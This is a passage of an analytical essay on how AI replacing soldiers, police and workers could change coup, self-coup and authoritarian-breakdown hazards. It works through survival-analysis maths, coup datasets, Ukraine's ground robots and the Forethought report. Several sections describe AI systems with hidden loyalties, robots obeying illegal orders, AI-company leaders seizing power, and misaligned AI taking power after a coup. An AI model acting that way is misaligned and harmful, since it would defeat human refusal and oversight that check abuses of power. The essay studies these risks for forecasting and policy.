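# How Much AI That Replaces Soldiers, Police and Workers Should Multiply Estimates of Coup and Breakdown Risk

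## Hazards, multipliers and the events they describe

Political scientists estimate the risk of a coup by counting past coups and dividing by the number of years in which one could have happened. Forecasters can use the resulting rate as long as the future resembles the past. AI may make the future different, because past rulers and plotters all needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and AI systems and robots could take over some of that work (AI replacement, for short). One common adjustment is to multiply the historical rate by some factor, perhaps 5 or 20. Whether a factor that large is defensible depends on exactly what it multiplies. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, provides the terms needed to specify this.

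The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs per unit of time among cases where it has not yet occurred. If 1,000 governments hold office on 1 January and 20 of them fall to coups by the end of December, the hazard is about 2% a year. The next year's calculation starts from the 980 that remain.

The baseline hazard is the hazard before any adjustment, here the historical rate for comparable countries. The multiplier, or hazard ratio, is the hazard with a risk factor present divided by the hazard without it. Proportional hazards is the assumption that a risk factor multiplies the baseline hazard by the same number at every moment. Under this assumption, a shock that triples a ruler's hazard in the first month in office would also triple it in the twentieth year.

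Researchers who study how long leaders last usually write the assumption in a form that the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972:

h(t|x) = h0(t) · exp(bx)

Here h0(t) is the baseline hazard at time t, x is 1 when the risk factor is present and 0 when it is absent, and b measures the strength of the factor's effect. The hazard is h0(t)·exp(b) with the factor and h0(t) without it, so the multiplier is their ratio, exp(b). A b of 1.61 corresponds to a multiplier of 5, a b of 3.00 to a multiplier of 20, and a b of 0 to no effect.

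The formula makes two assumptions that matter for AI, and real political risks may not follow either of them. The first is that separate risk factors multiply, so a factor of 3 and a factor of 4 together multiply the hazard by 12. The second is that, if x can take values between 0 and 1, setting x to 0.5 gives the square root of the full multiplier. For example, if replacing an entire army with AI multiplied the hazard by 20, replacing half of it would multiply the hazard by about 4.5.

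Cox's method also estimates b without estimating h0(t), so hazard ratios are often published without a baseline. The forecaster has to supply one, and deciding which countries are "comparable" takes much judgement. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict*, partly address this with a frailty term, an extra number for each country that averages 1 and scales its baseline up or down to account for factors the other variables miss. They also warn against taking proportional hazards for granted, since an effect may grow or fade with time.

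### From a hazard to a probability

A hazard is a rate, and most people who ask for a forecast want a probability over some period. For a constant baseline hazard λ, a multiplier m and a window of T years, the probability of at least one event is

p = 1 − exp(−mλT)

In a very short interval dt, a government avoids the event with probability 1 − mλ·dt. Multiplying these probabilities across all the intervals in T years gives exp(−mλT), the probability of avoiding the event for the whole period, so p = 1 − exp(−mλT).

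This example assumes a baseline hazard of 0.05% a year for a successful seizure of power, over a window of ten years. That hazard equals one seizure per 2,000 country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year.

| Multiplier m | mλT | Probability over ten years | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.50% | 200 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 2.47% | 41 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 9.52% | 11 |

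The 0.05% and the ten years are illustrative values for a rich and stable country and were not estimated from data. Every later worked example keeps them so that the effect of changing m is easy to see.

At these low rates the probability rises almost in proportion to the multiplier, but slightly more slowly because it can never pass 100%. The formula also assumes that the multiplier applies throughout the ten-year window. If AI replacement arrived only after five years, a multiplier of 20 would apply for half the window, and the exponent would become −λ(5 + 20 × 5). The ten-year probability would then be 5.1% instead of 9.5%, so a forecaster who quotes a multiplier also needs to give its start date.

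### Three ratios that are easy to confuse

Published studies of coups and leader survival do not all measure effects in the same unit. Some give hazard ratios, some give odds ratios, and others divide one probability by another. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A single work can mix these measures. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) uses a Cox model for how long leaders stay in office and a logit model, whose coefficients convert into odds ratios, for the conditions under which leaders try to overstay their terms.

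The distinction between hazard ratios, probability ratios and odds ratios hardly matters when the event is rare. With the illustrative baseline and a hazard ratio of 5, the ten-year probability rises from 0.50% to 2.47%. The ratio of probabilities is 4.95 and the odds ratio is 5.05.

Now raise the baseline hazard to 5% a year, a figure for a very coup-prone country, and leave the hazard ratio at 5.

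| Baseline hazard | Ten-year probability without and with the factor | Hazard ratio | Ratio of probabilities | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% a year | 0.50% and 2.47% | 5 | 4.95 | 5.05 |
| 5% a year | 39.3% and 91.8% | 5 | 2.33 | 17.2 |

The same effect on the hazard is 2.33 in one unit and 17.2 in another. A forecaster who mistook 17.2 for a multiplier and applied it to the illustrative baseline would report a ten-year risk of 8.3% instead of the correct 2.5%.

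Much of the gap between the odds ratio and the hazard ratio comes from the length of the observation period. Researchers commonly divide history into country-years and record whether a coup occurred in each. Over one year, the 5% case gives an odds ratio of 5.5, which is close enough to the hazard ratio of 5 for most purposes. An odds ratio from yearly data on an uncommon event can therefore usually be used as a hazard ratio, but one from data on whole decades or reigns cannot.

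### Coups, self-coups and authoritarian breakdown

A multiplier also has to apply to a specific event, and "losing power" covers several. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders of the state to remove the sitting ruler. In Guinea-Bissau, for example, the military took power on 26 November 2025 and stopped the announcement of election results. The officers made General Horta N'tam head of state, and he promised a one-year transition. AllAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) found the junta still in place on the coup's first anniversary.

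In a self-coup, a ruler already in office illegally seizes extra power. In 1992 Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and governed by decree. Scholars disagree about how broadly to define the term. Zhu prefers "autocoup" and restricts it to leaders who use extra-constitutional means to stay in office past the constitutional limit, which excludes a president who illegally overrides the legislature but leaves office on time. By that definition, there were 83 attempts worldwide between 1945 and 2023, about one a year, and 64 succeeded.

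Authoritarian breakdown is the end of an autocratic regime by coup, uprising, election, war or negotiated exit. The Tanzanian army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, which was a breakdown but not a coup, because the army was foreign. A coup can also occur without a breakdown, as when one general deposes another and the same military regime continues. The soldiers who overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023 ended a democracy, so their coup was not an authoritarian breakdown either.

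A technology that lets a ruler do without soldiers might make a self-coup easier and a coup against that ruler harder, and a single multiplier on "coup risk" would hide both effects. Survival analysts treat different ways of losing power as competing risks, which means that each has its own hazard and that one occurring rules out the others. Chiozza and Goemans do this for national leaders, with one hazard for a regular departure and another for forcible removal. A self-coup fits the scheme less neatly because the ruler stays, so it needs a separate hazard.

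Each hazard of a successful seizure is the attempt rate (how often people try) multiplied by the success probability (the share of attempts that succeed). Roughly half of all recorded coup attempts have succeeded, so a baseline built from attempts will be about twice as high as one built from successes.

### The coup record since 1950

Most of the coup rates that forecasters quote come from one dataset. To build it, Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, started from 14 earlier lists, which together held 2,141 possible coups up to 2006. Many entries lacked a full date or relied on a single source, so Powell and Thyne checked those against newspapers and histories. The 809 entries they rejected included 171 for which they could find no evidence that anything had happened, 167 that involved no open move to take power, and 153 that were insurgent fighting.

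Their rules require the target to be the chief executive, so a mutiny over food rations does not count. The perpetrators must belong to the state, as soldiers or civilians, and foreign powers may only assist. The act must be illegal and overt, but no one needs to die. Plots and rumours do not count, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed, although it removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days.

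Powell and Thyne also discarded 52 self-coups, which are seizures of power by rulers. Multiplying a baseline from their data to account for AI therefore gives an estimate only for coups against rulers.

The original paper lists 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, 227 of them successful. Its authors have kept adding to the list, and *coups and regimes*, an online study that uses their data, counts 491 attempts and 245 successes. The online version of Zhu's thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, also gives 245 successes for 1950 to 2024, so the study's total is not missing any successful coup from 2024.

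Three more attempts followed in late 2025. Takeovers succeeded in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed in Benin, according to an analysis by Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell that allAfrica carried that December. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta in Niger's capital, Niamey, for several hours before the defence ministry said it had regained control. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) called the episode a mutiny, while Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), treated it as an apparent bid for power. The dataset includes the episode only if it was a bid for power, and Powell and Thyne have tentatively entered it as a coup attempt.

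That brings the total to about 495 attempts and 247 successes. Both figures are provisional because ADF Magazine mentions a failed 2024 attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that the 491 may or may not include, and Powell and Thyne, in the note on Niger in their online data, announce substantial revisions to the whole series.

The 495 attempts over nearly 77 years average about 6.4 a year worldwide. For a forecast about one country, the rate per country-year is more useful. *coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts in slightly more than 12,000 country-years, which is about 4% a year. The same division gives 2% for successes.

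Coup attempts have become much less frequent since the 1960s, which these averages don't show. The Hindu calculated from the same data that the world saw 12.3 attempts a year in the 1960s and 2.44 a year from 2010 to 2019. The choice of decade can therefore change the baseline by a factor of five, as much as one of the multipliers worked through above. The drop per country is steeper because there are more countries now. Part of the decline has since reversed. Ben Hammou and Powell count 11 successful and five failed coups in Africa from 2020 to early December 2025, or about 2.7 a year, more than the whole world averaged in the 2010s.

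Geography matters at least as much. Powell and Thyne found 169 coup attempts in Africa between 1950 and 2010 and 12 in Europe, four of which succeeded. If Europe had an average of 30 to 35 states in those years, its rate of successful coups was about 0.2% per state per year. That is a tenth of the world average but still four times the illustrative baseline.

The count also depends on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses broader rules and lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 are realized coups, 408 are attempts and 281 are conspiracies. Without the conspiracies, the total is 880, nearly 1.8 times Powell and Thyne's, over an only slightly longer period. A multiplier estimated from one list does not automatically apply to a baseline from the other.

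The baseline risk also matters when a forecaster applies one country's multiplier to another. A multiplier of 20 raises the illustrative 0.05% a year to 1%, half the average rate of successful coups in the Powell and Thyne data. Applied to that 2% average, it gives 40% a year, or a successful coup every two and a half years on average. Few countries have had successful coups that often for long.

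## Which risks rise and which fall when AI replaces people

The case for adjusting historical rates rests on an old observation about power, which is that nobody can hold it alone. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar built an argument about AI on this observation in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Their argument has five steps:

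1. Anyone who wants to take or keep power needs many people to do the work.
2. Those people can refuse.
3. AI systems and robots could do the same work.
4. Such systems could be loyal to one person or a small group.
5. A check on the seizure and abuse of power would therefore disappear.

Political scientists have long accepted that rulers need people. Boix and Svolik (2009) observe that most dictators directly control too few resources to govern alone, so they seek powerful supporters and share power with them. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, calls these supporters the ruling coalition, which can include party leaders, traditional elites and the generals in charge of repression. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this dependence to ordinary citizens, whom a state needs to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and, for the most part, comply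 voluntarily most of the time.

A regime can fall within days when soldiers refuse to use force against protesters. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator, ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests then spread across the country, and the army stopped using force against them. Svolik recounts that soldiers arrested Ceaușescu within three days.

The claim that AI could do this work is about future systems. Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. The systems of early 2025 were far from having these abilities, according to the report, but many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years. A plotter could act before machines can replace a whole army.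 Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the armed forces stayed out of the way.

More of the argument depends on loyalty, because a ruler who replaced soldiers with AI systems but could not make them obey would gain little. Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey one leader by default, since legislators, courts and the public would press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to demand obedience, and a war could push a military to deploy systems before anyone has examined them properly. Designers would also struggle to specify what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict, and the robots carry out some illegal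 orders. A system could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else.

If all this holds, replacing security forces with AI removes two checks, which Kulveit and colleagues distinguish in their discussion of the police, intelligence services and military. A government that antagonises these forces too much risks being overthrown by them, or having them stand aside while someone else overthrows it. Their members can also refuse particular orders. Losing the first check makes a sitting ruler safer, but losing the second makes it easier to seize power.

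### What soldiers, police and workers can each withhold

Soldiers can refuse to use force against an uprising. Police and internal security agencies carry out most everyday repression, but they lack the numbers, equipment and training to stop tens of thousands of people. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, therefore calls soldiers the dictator's "repressive agent of last resort". But an army that can crush an uprising can also remove the dictator. Economists use the term moral hazard for situations like this, in which an agent can use what the employer provides against the employer's interests.

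Armies have used this position to bargain. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that when a regime faces mass, organised and potentially violent opposition, only the military can defeat that opposition, and it exploits this. His earlier essay includes the case of Cuba in 1936, when President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress did so because it expected a coup otherwise.

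In Tunisia, Habib Bourguiba and his successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, took the opposite approach and kept the army small, badly equipped and out of politics. This did not protect Bourguiba from Ben Ali, a regime insider who removed him in 1987. When protests overwhelmed the police in the winter of 2010–11, the army had little reason to rescue Ben Ali, and its chief of staff defied his orders to help. Svolik presents this as a dilemma in which a dictator can reduce the threat from the masses by relying on soldiers for repression, but only by increasing the threat from the soldiers.

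Obedient machines would give a ruler enough force to defeat an uprising without an officer corps that could turn on him, so the risks of a coup and of an uprising could fall together. Historical data on armies cannot show this directly, because every ruler in the data had to accept some of one risk to reduce the other.

Police can withhold enforcement, meaning the daily work of watching, identifying and arresting people. They too can exploit their position. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model a ruler who relies on security agents to stop opponents from organising. These agents can use their influence to take a larger share of the benefits of power at the ruler's expense ("politics") or enrich themselves by other means ("corruption"). Automated surveillance needs fewer such agents, and it would affect uprisings at an earlier stage than robot soldiers would. Kulveit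 and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. Replacing police mainly lowers the attempt rate of uprisings, while replacing soldiers mainly lowers their success probability.

Civil servants are closer to police than to soldiers. They can delay an order, refuse it or leak it. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws selectively against opponents. The loss of human discretion would matter most in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

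Workers can withhold output and the tax revenue it generates. About 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. A government in such an economy loses revenue when its citizens strike, emigrate or stop investing in their skills, so it has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI produced most of the output, the government could tax the profits of AI firms instead and would have less to fear from a strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue.

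This effect is much slower than the others, because a change in the tax base alters a government's incentives over years, while soldiers who refuse orders can decide a coup in an afternoon. But people who lose their jobs also have more to protest about. Forethought lists job losses among the upheavals that could raise the risk of both coups and democratic backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on a leader. Replacing workers could therefore lead more people to protest while giving them less leverage.

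### Four events and their directions

The record of how dictators fall shows how much depends on the event. Svolik classified 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008:

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
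| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that the military was involved in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period.

As an illustration, suppose AI replacement halved the hazards of insider removal and uprising and left the other three unchanged. If the shares in the table roughly reflect the relative size of each hazard, the dictator's total hazard would fall to 61% of its former level. If instead a few officers controlled the machines, so that the hazard of insider removal doubled while that of an uprising still halved, the total would rise to 162% of its former level. In this example, changing who holds command moves the overall multiplier from 0.6 to 1.6. Neither figure covers self-coups.

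#### An officers' coup against a ruler

The risk of a coup by officers could rise or fall. If AI replaces soldiers and the ruler commands it directly, officers lose the troops they would have used against him. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials do not build independent power bases or defy authority out of personal conviction, provided someone controls them successfully.

But if command passes through a handful of officers, they need fewer accomplices for a coup than before. Recruiting accomplices is dangerous because anyone approached may inform the ruler, and a plot among five people has fewer potential informers than one among five hundred. An autocrat who already dominates his generals can probably keep command of the machines too, so his risk probably falls. A new or weak ruler who relies on the generals to buy and run the machines may be in more danger.

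#### A self-coup in a democracy

Replacing people with AI raises the risk of a coup in mature democracies. Coups are rare there because, according to Forethought, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A president who wanted to close the legislature would need some soldiers to cooperate and the rest to stay in barracks. Machines loyal to the president would reduce that need. Loyal AI systems in the civil service could also help the president long before any use of force, for instance by selecting opponents to prosecute.

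Part of the increase in risk would come from leaders who now don't try to overstay their terms. Zhu counted 83 attempts by leaders to overstay illegally, of which 64 succeeded. If all 83 had succeeded, the number of successes would have been only about 30% higher, so a larger multiplier would require more attempts. However, Zhu's cases include autocracies, and attempts in established democracies may succeed less often, which would leave more room for the success rate to rise.

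#### An uprising against an autocrat

Replacing people with AI probably lowers the risk that a popular uprising overthrows the ruler. Machines would fire on crowds that conscripts might spare, and automated surveillance would make it harder for crowds to form. Mass unemployment would raise the risk by making more people willing to protest. But this probably would not outweigh the other effects if the ruler's forces were fully obedient, because large crowds have usually won by persuading the army to stop defending the ruler. While many soldiers and police are still human, though, unemployment could grow faster than the forces become obedient, and the risk might rise for a time.

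#### A seizure by people who control an AI company

Replacing people with AI raises the risk that an AI company's leaders seize power, though nobody can measure the level that risk starts from. Forethought describes how it could happen. The leaders replace researchers with AI systems that obey them, which removes the employees most likely to notice and report a plot. They then have sole use of systems that can hack, plan and design weapons. With these, they could take over the state's automated military equipment or build their own in automated factories. Building a private army today takes many people a long time, and someone would notice, but a mostly automated effort might be quick and hard to detect.

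Each stage requires abilities that no company has demonstrated, and the sequence also assumes that rivals fall far behind. The historical record can't show whether an estimate of this risk is too high or too low. Powell and Thyne's data exclude seizures of power by company executives, because executives are not part of the state. The recorded rate is therefore zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so a forecaster has to estimate this risk separately and add it to the others.

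| Event | Effect of AI replacement on the hazard | Main mechanism | What could reverse the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' coup against a ruler | Probably lower for an established autocrat, higher where a few officers hold command | Officers lose their own troops, or need fewer accomplices | A change in who controls the command system |
| Self-coup in a democracy | Higher | Soldiers and officials can no longer block illegal orders | Systems that refuse illegal orders from anyone |
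| Uprising against an autocrat | Lower | Machines do not side with crowds, and surveillance stops crowds from forming | Mass unemployment while many soldiers and police are still human |
| Seizure by people who control an AI company | Higher, with no recorded cases to start from | Leaders need fewer employees and gain sole use of powerful systems | Capable rivals and outside inspection |

The events also affect one another. A successful self-coup turns a democracy into an autocracy. If the new ruler controls automated forces, the later hazards of a coup and an uprising may both be low, and this lower hazard of authoritarian breakdown would benefit only the ruler.

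### Objections to the argument

AI developers could build systems that follow the law. If a president then illegally ordered the army to close the legislature, every unit would refuse at once, and nobody could bribe or frighten the systems into complying. Replacing soldiers with such systems would lower the risk of a self-coup, so the multiplier should be below 1. Forethought recommends requiring military AI to follow the law and dividing command so that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

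The obstacles are partly institutional. When the report appeared in 2025, military AI systems followed instructions and left legal judgement to their human operators. Commanders may not want to buy a weapon that can refuse an order they insist is lawful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for nuclear weapons, where human control has been necessary to avoid war, and asks whether military AI could leave room for human disobedience. A leader can also take power through steps that are each lawful, or change the law first. In an autocracy the ruler largely makes the law, so obeying it would not stop a robot from attacking protesters. The objection is therefore strongest for self-coups in countries with independent courts and matters little for uprisings against autocrats.

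Another objection is that the AI may not stay loyal to the plotter. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) to seize power. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and cannot easily use people to control it. Forethought accepts that the AI systems might later take power from a plotter whose coup had succeeded. Fear of that outcome might deter careful plotters. Where it does not, the forecaster has to count the risk of an AI takeover after the coup as well as the risk of the coup itself.

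Hacking could make autocracies in particular less secure. Forethought notes that if one developer's AI designed most of a country's weapons in a hurry, many of them might share the same software flaws, and an attacker who found a few could disable or capture much of the force. Human armies do not have this weakness, and they contain people with their own reasons to defend the regime. Svolik observes that officers from Syria's Alawi minority, to which the ruling Assad family belonged, had an incentive to fight hard because they feared that all Alawis would fall with the government. Robots would have no such incentive and would obey whoever captured the command system. These weaknesses are a good reason to doubt that an automated autocracy would be nearly permanent, although the people best placed to capture the system would be a few insiders or a foreign power rather than a crowd.

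Finally, a ruler who replaces soldiers with AI still needs engineers, chip suppliers and AI firms, so dependence may shift to them rather than disappear. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that states which build AI into their basic functions lose control to a form of power that law cannot reach, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable. He cites the ambition of Palantir, an American data company, to become "the US government's central operating system". His argument is legal theory and includes no case in which a supplier overruled an autocrat, but it identifies people whom the five-step argument tends to leave out.

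A dispute in the United States illustrates such dependence. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, although a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

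Anthropic tried to withhold its product from certain uses, much as a soldier might refuse an order. But the government responded by designating the company a risk, and a government can also look for a supplier that sets fewer conditions. Anthropic could at least go to court, where a company in a dictatorship could not expect much success. Replacing soldiers with AI also reduces the number of people who can refuse, from the many thousands in an army to the management of a few companies. Dependence on suppliers probably keeps the multiplier for a self-coup below what full replacement would otherwise imply, but it is a weaker safeguard than a large army of soldiers who can each refuse.

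### How far replacement had gone by late 2026

A multiplier needs a start date, so a forecaster also has to judge how much replacement has already happened. Ukraine is the best-documented military case. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives the Defence Ministry's monthly counts of supply and evacuation missions by ground robots, which rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August. The state news agency Укрінформ reported 31,398 missions in October, about 1,000 a day and four times the January level (*НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць*, 2026).

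Ukraine adopted the robots because it was short of soldiers and wanted to keep those it had alive. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that machines increasingly hold the front line. Most of the ground robots do not fight, however. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) found that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, roughly 95% of robot tasks were supply or evacuation and only 2% were combat. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handled up to 90% of deliveries. A driver who refuses to bring ammunition can hold up an operation, so replacing drivers also removes some human discretion, though much less than using robots that decide whether to shoot.

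In July 2026 a Ukrainian sea drone landed a ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it attacked targets with a machine gun. Bidochko describes the weapon as remotely operated with AI-assisted targeting, so a person could still decline to fire. In early November Russian sources reported an assault near the town of Lyman by 28 armed Ukrainian robots, some with grenade launchers and anti-tank weapons (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). No soldiers accompanied them, and Russian drones defeated the attack (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe expects later assaults to do better because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

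Failure against an army with its own drones is weak evidence of how the same machines would perform against an unarmed crowd. The more important limit is how much they can do without a human operator. *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, 2026), a report for the Ukrainian agency UNIAN, states that the machines can already carry out some of their tasks autonomously. Where a human operator still directs the robot from a screen, the operator is safer and easier to supervise than an infantryman but can still refuse orders.

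In policing, AI has reduced the labour needed to find people more than the labour needed to arrest them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including licence-plate readers, facial recognition vans and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a Chinese predictive policing system. Staff remained part of the process, but the arrangements for human oversight failed because users followed them poorly. Headcount can therefore understate replacement, since an officer who approves whatever the software recommends is still on the payroll but no longer provides much of a check.

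The same study found that governments had centralised administrative data and used it for law enforcement and political punishment. It also found that systems under executive direction, especially in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. In civil administration, the use of software had spread further than the replacement of staff. Veitch describes Palantir and similar companies working their way into American departments that handle health care, tax and defence. Such contracts give a government more capacity and make it depend on new suppliers, but they do not show that it can manage without its officials. In a ten-year forecast starting in December 2026, a multiplier based on full replacement should therefore not apply from the first year.

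## How often human refusal stops a seizure of power

AI that always obeys can raise the risk of a successful seizure of power only by as much as human refusal now lowers it. Some attempts fail because soldiers or officials refuse to go along. Coup data include these failures and put a low upper limit on how much preventing them could multiply the risk. Other attempts never happen because potential plotters expect to fail. These leave no record, so forecasters have only indirect evidence about them.

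### Attempts that fail

The hazard of a successful seizure is the attempt rate *a* multiplied by the success probability *s*. Suppose AI replacement leaves the attempt rate unchanged and makes every attempt succeed. The hazard then rises from a·s to a, so the multiplier is

m = a / (a·s) = 1/s

No probability can exceed 1, so 1/s is the highest possible multiplier while the number of attempts stays the same.

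In Powell and Thyne's original data, 49.7% of coup attempts succeeded, which gives a ceiling of 2.01, or 2.00 with the updated totals. In the illustrative country with a baseline hazard of 0.05% a year, the ten-year probability would rise from 0.50% to 1.00% if every attempt succeeded.

Other periods, regions and definitions give somewhat different ceilings:

| Record | Successes and attempts | Share | Ceiling (1/s) |
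|---|---|---|---|
| Coups worldwide, 1950–2010 (Powell and Thyne) | 227 of 457 | 49.7% | 2.0 |
| Africa only | 87 of 169 | 51.5% | 1.9 |
| Middle East only | 33 of 72 | 45.8% | 2.2 |
| Europe only | 4 of 12 | 33.3% | 3.0 |
| Worldwide, 2003–2010 only | 12 of 18 | 67% | 1.5 |
| Coups since 1945 (Cline Center) | 472 of 880 | 53.6% | 1.9 |
| The same, with conspiracies as failed attempts | 472 of 1,161 | 40.7% | 2.5 |
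| Leaders who tried to overstay (Zhu) | 64 of 83 | 77% | 1.3 |

The European figure is the most relevant to rich democracies and also the least certain. With only 12 attempts, the underlying success probability could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 61%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 1.6 to 7. A forecaster might think that an attempt in Canada would succeed only one time in ten, which would put the ceiling there at 10. In that case, if the annual risk of a successful attempt is 0.05%, attempts must occur at a rate of 0.5% a year, or once every 200 country-years. Forty such countries would have produced about 15 attempts since 1950, which the forecaster can check against the historical record.

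Even the maximum multiplier of 2 overstates the effect of removing refusal, because attempts also fail for other reasons. Informers expose plotters, loyal troops outgun them, and some plotters fail to find the ruler they meant to arrest. If refusal caused 60% of failures, removing it would raise the success probability from 50% to 80%, a multiplier of 1.6. Nobody has sorted all the failures in the dataset by cause, but refusal clearly caused some of them. One example is the 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, whose failure Powell and Thyne attribute to his lack of support throughout the military.

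The seven-day rule for success has the opposite effect. Under this rule, a junta that holds power for two weeks and then gives up because nobody will work for it counts as a success. A forecaster who cares about seizures that last for years should use a lower success probability, which gives a higher ceiling.

### Attempts that nobody makes

The prevented fraction, *f*, covers both kinds of refusal. It is the share of otherwise successful seizures that human refusal now stops or deters. Let N be the rate at which seizures would succeed if nobody refused. Refusal removes the fraction f of them, so the hazard in the historical data is N(1 − f). Without refusal the hazard would be N, and the multiplier would be

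m = N / [N(1 − f)] = 1/(1 − f)

This is a maximum because AI may replace only some of the people who refuse.

| Prevented fraction f | Maximum multiplier | Seizures prevented for each one that succeeds | Ten-year probability from a 0.05% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 4.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 39.3% |

When f, the fraction of seizures that refusal prevents, is high, small changes in f have a large effect on the multiplier. If one forecaster puts f at 0.9 and another at 0.99, their multipliers differ by a factor of ten. A multiplier of 5 requires an f of 0.8, and a multiplier of 20 requires 0.95.

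Failed attempts can account for only a small part of such numbers. The coup data contain about one failure for each success. Even if refusal caused every failure, a multiplier of 20 would mean that for each successful coup, refusal stopped one attempt and deterred 18 others that would have succeeded without it.

The claim's implications vary greatly with the cases it covers. Applying a multiplier of 20 to the roughly 247 successful coups since 1950 implies 4,940 potential seizures worldwide, of which about 4,450 never reached an attempt. Those would average 58 a year, nine times the actual rate of attempts. The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies, the only direct evidence of abandoned or foiled plots in these datasets, average between three and four a year. Most deterred plotters would never have formed a detectable conspiracy, so the comparison does not refute the multiplier, but nothing in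 the data supports it either.

In a rich and stable country with one successful seizure per 2,000 country-years, the same multiplier of 20 implies one potential seizure a century. That rate is much easier to believe, since it only requires that once a century somebody would want to take power illegally and could do so if every soldier and official obeyed. Refusal probably prevents a larger fraction of seizures where institutions are strong, because plotters there have more reason to fear it, so a multiplier that is reasonable for Denmark could be implausibly high for Sudan.

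The formula also assumes that no new plotters appear. N includes people who want power today and are held back by the prospect of refusal. It excludes people who would want power only because AI made a seizure possible, such as a company executive who has never had any use for an army. If their successful seizures would add a fraction g to N, the multiplier becomes (1 + g)/(1 − f). With f at 0.9 and g at 0.5, it is 15 instead of 10. Once new plotters appear, 1/(1 − f) is therefore no longer an upper limit, and there is no other to replace it, because historical data cannot limit how many people might acquire a new ambition.

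It is hard to tell a new plotter from a deterred one. A colonel may never have considered a coup because his troops would obviously not follow him. If he would act once he commanded machines, he could belong to either group. A forecaster can count him in f or in g. Counting him in f leaves the formula unchanged but makes f even harder to measure. Counting him in both would inflate the multiplier.

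### Do plotters respond to their chances?

Deterrence requires that people make fewer attempts when they expect to fail. The usual model of this is a gamble. If a successful coup is worth B to the plotters, a failed one costs them C, and p is the probability of success, they act only when

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(B + C)

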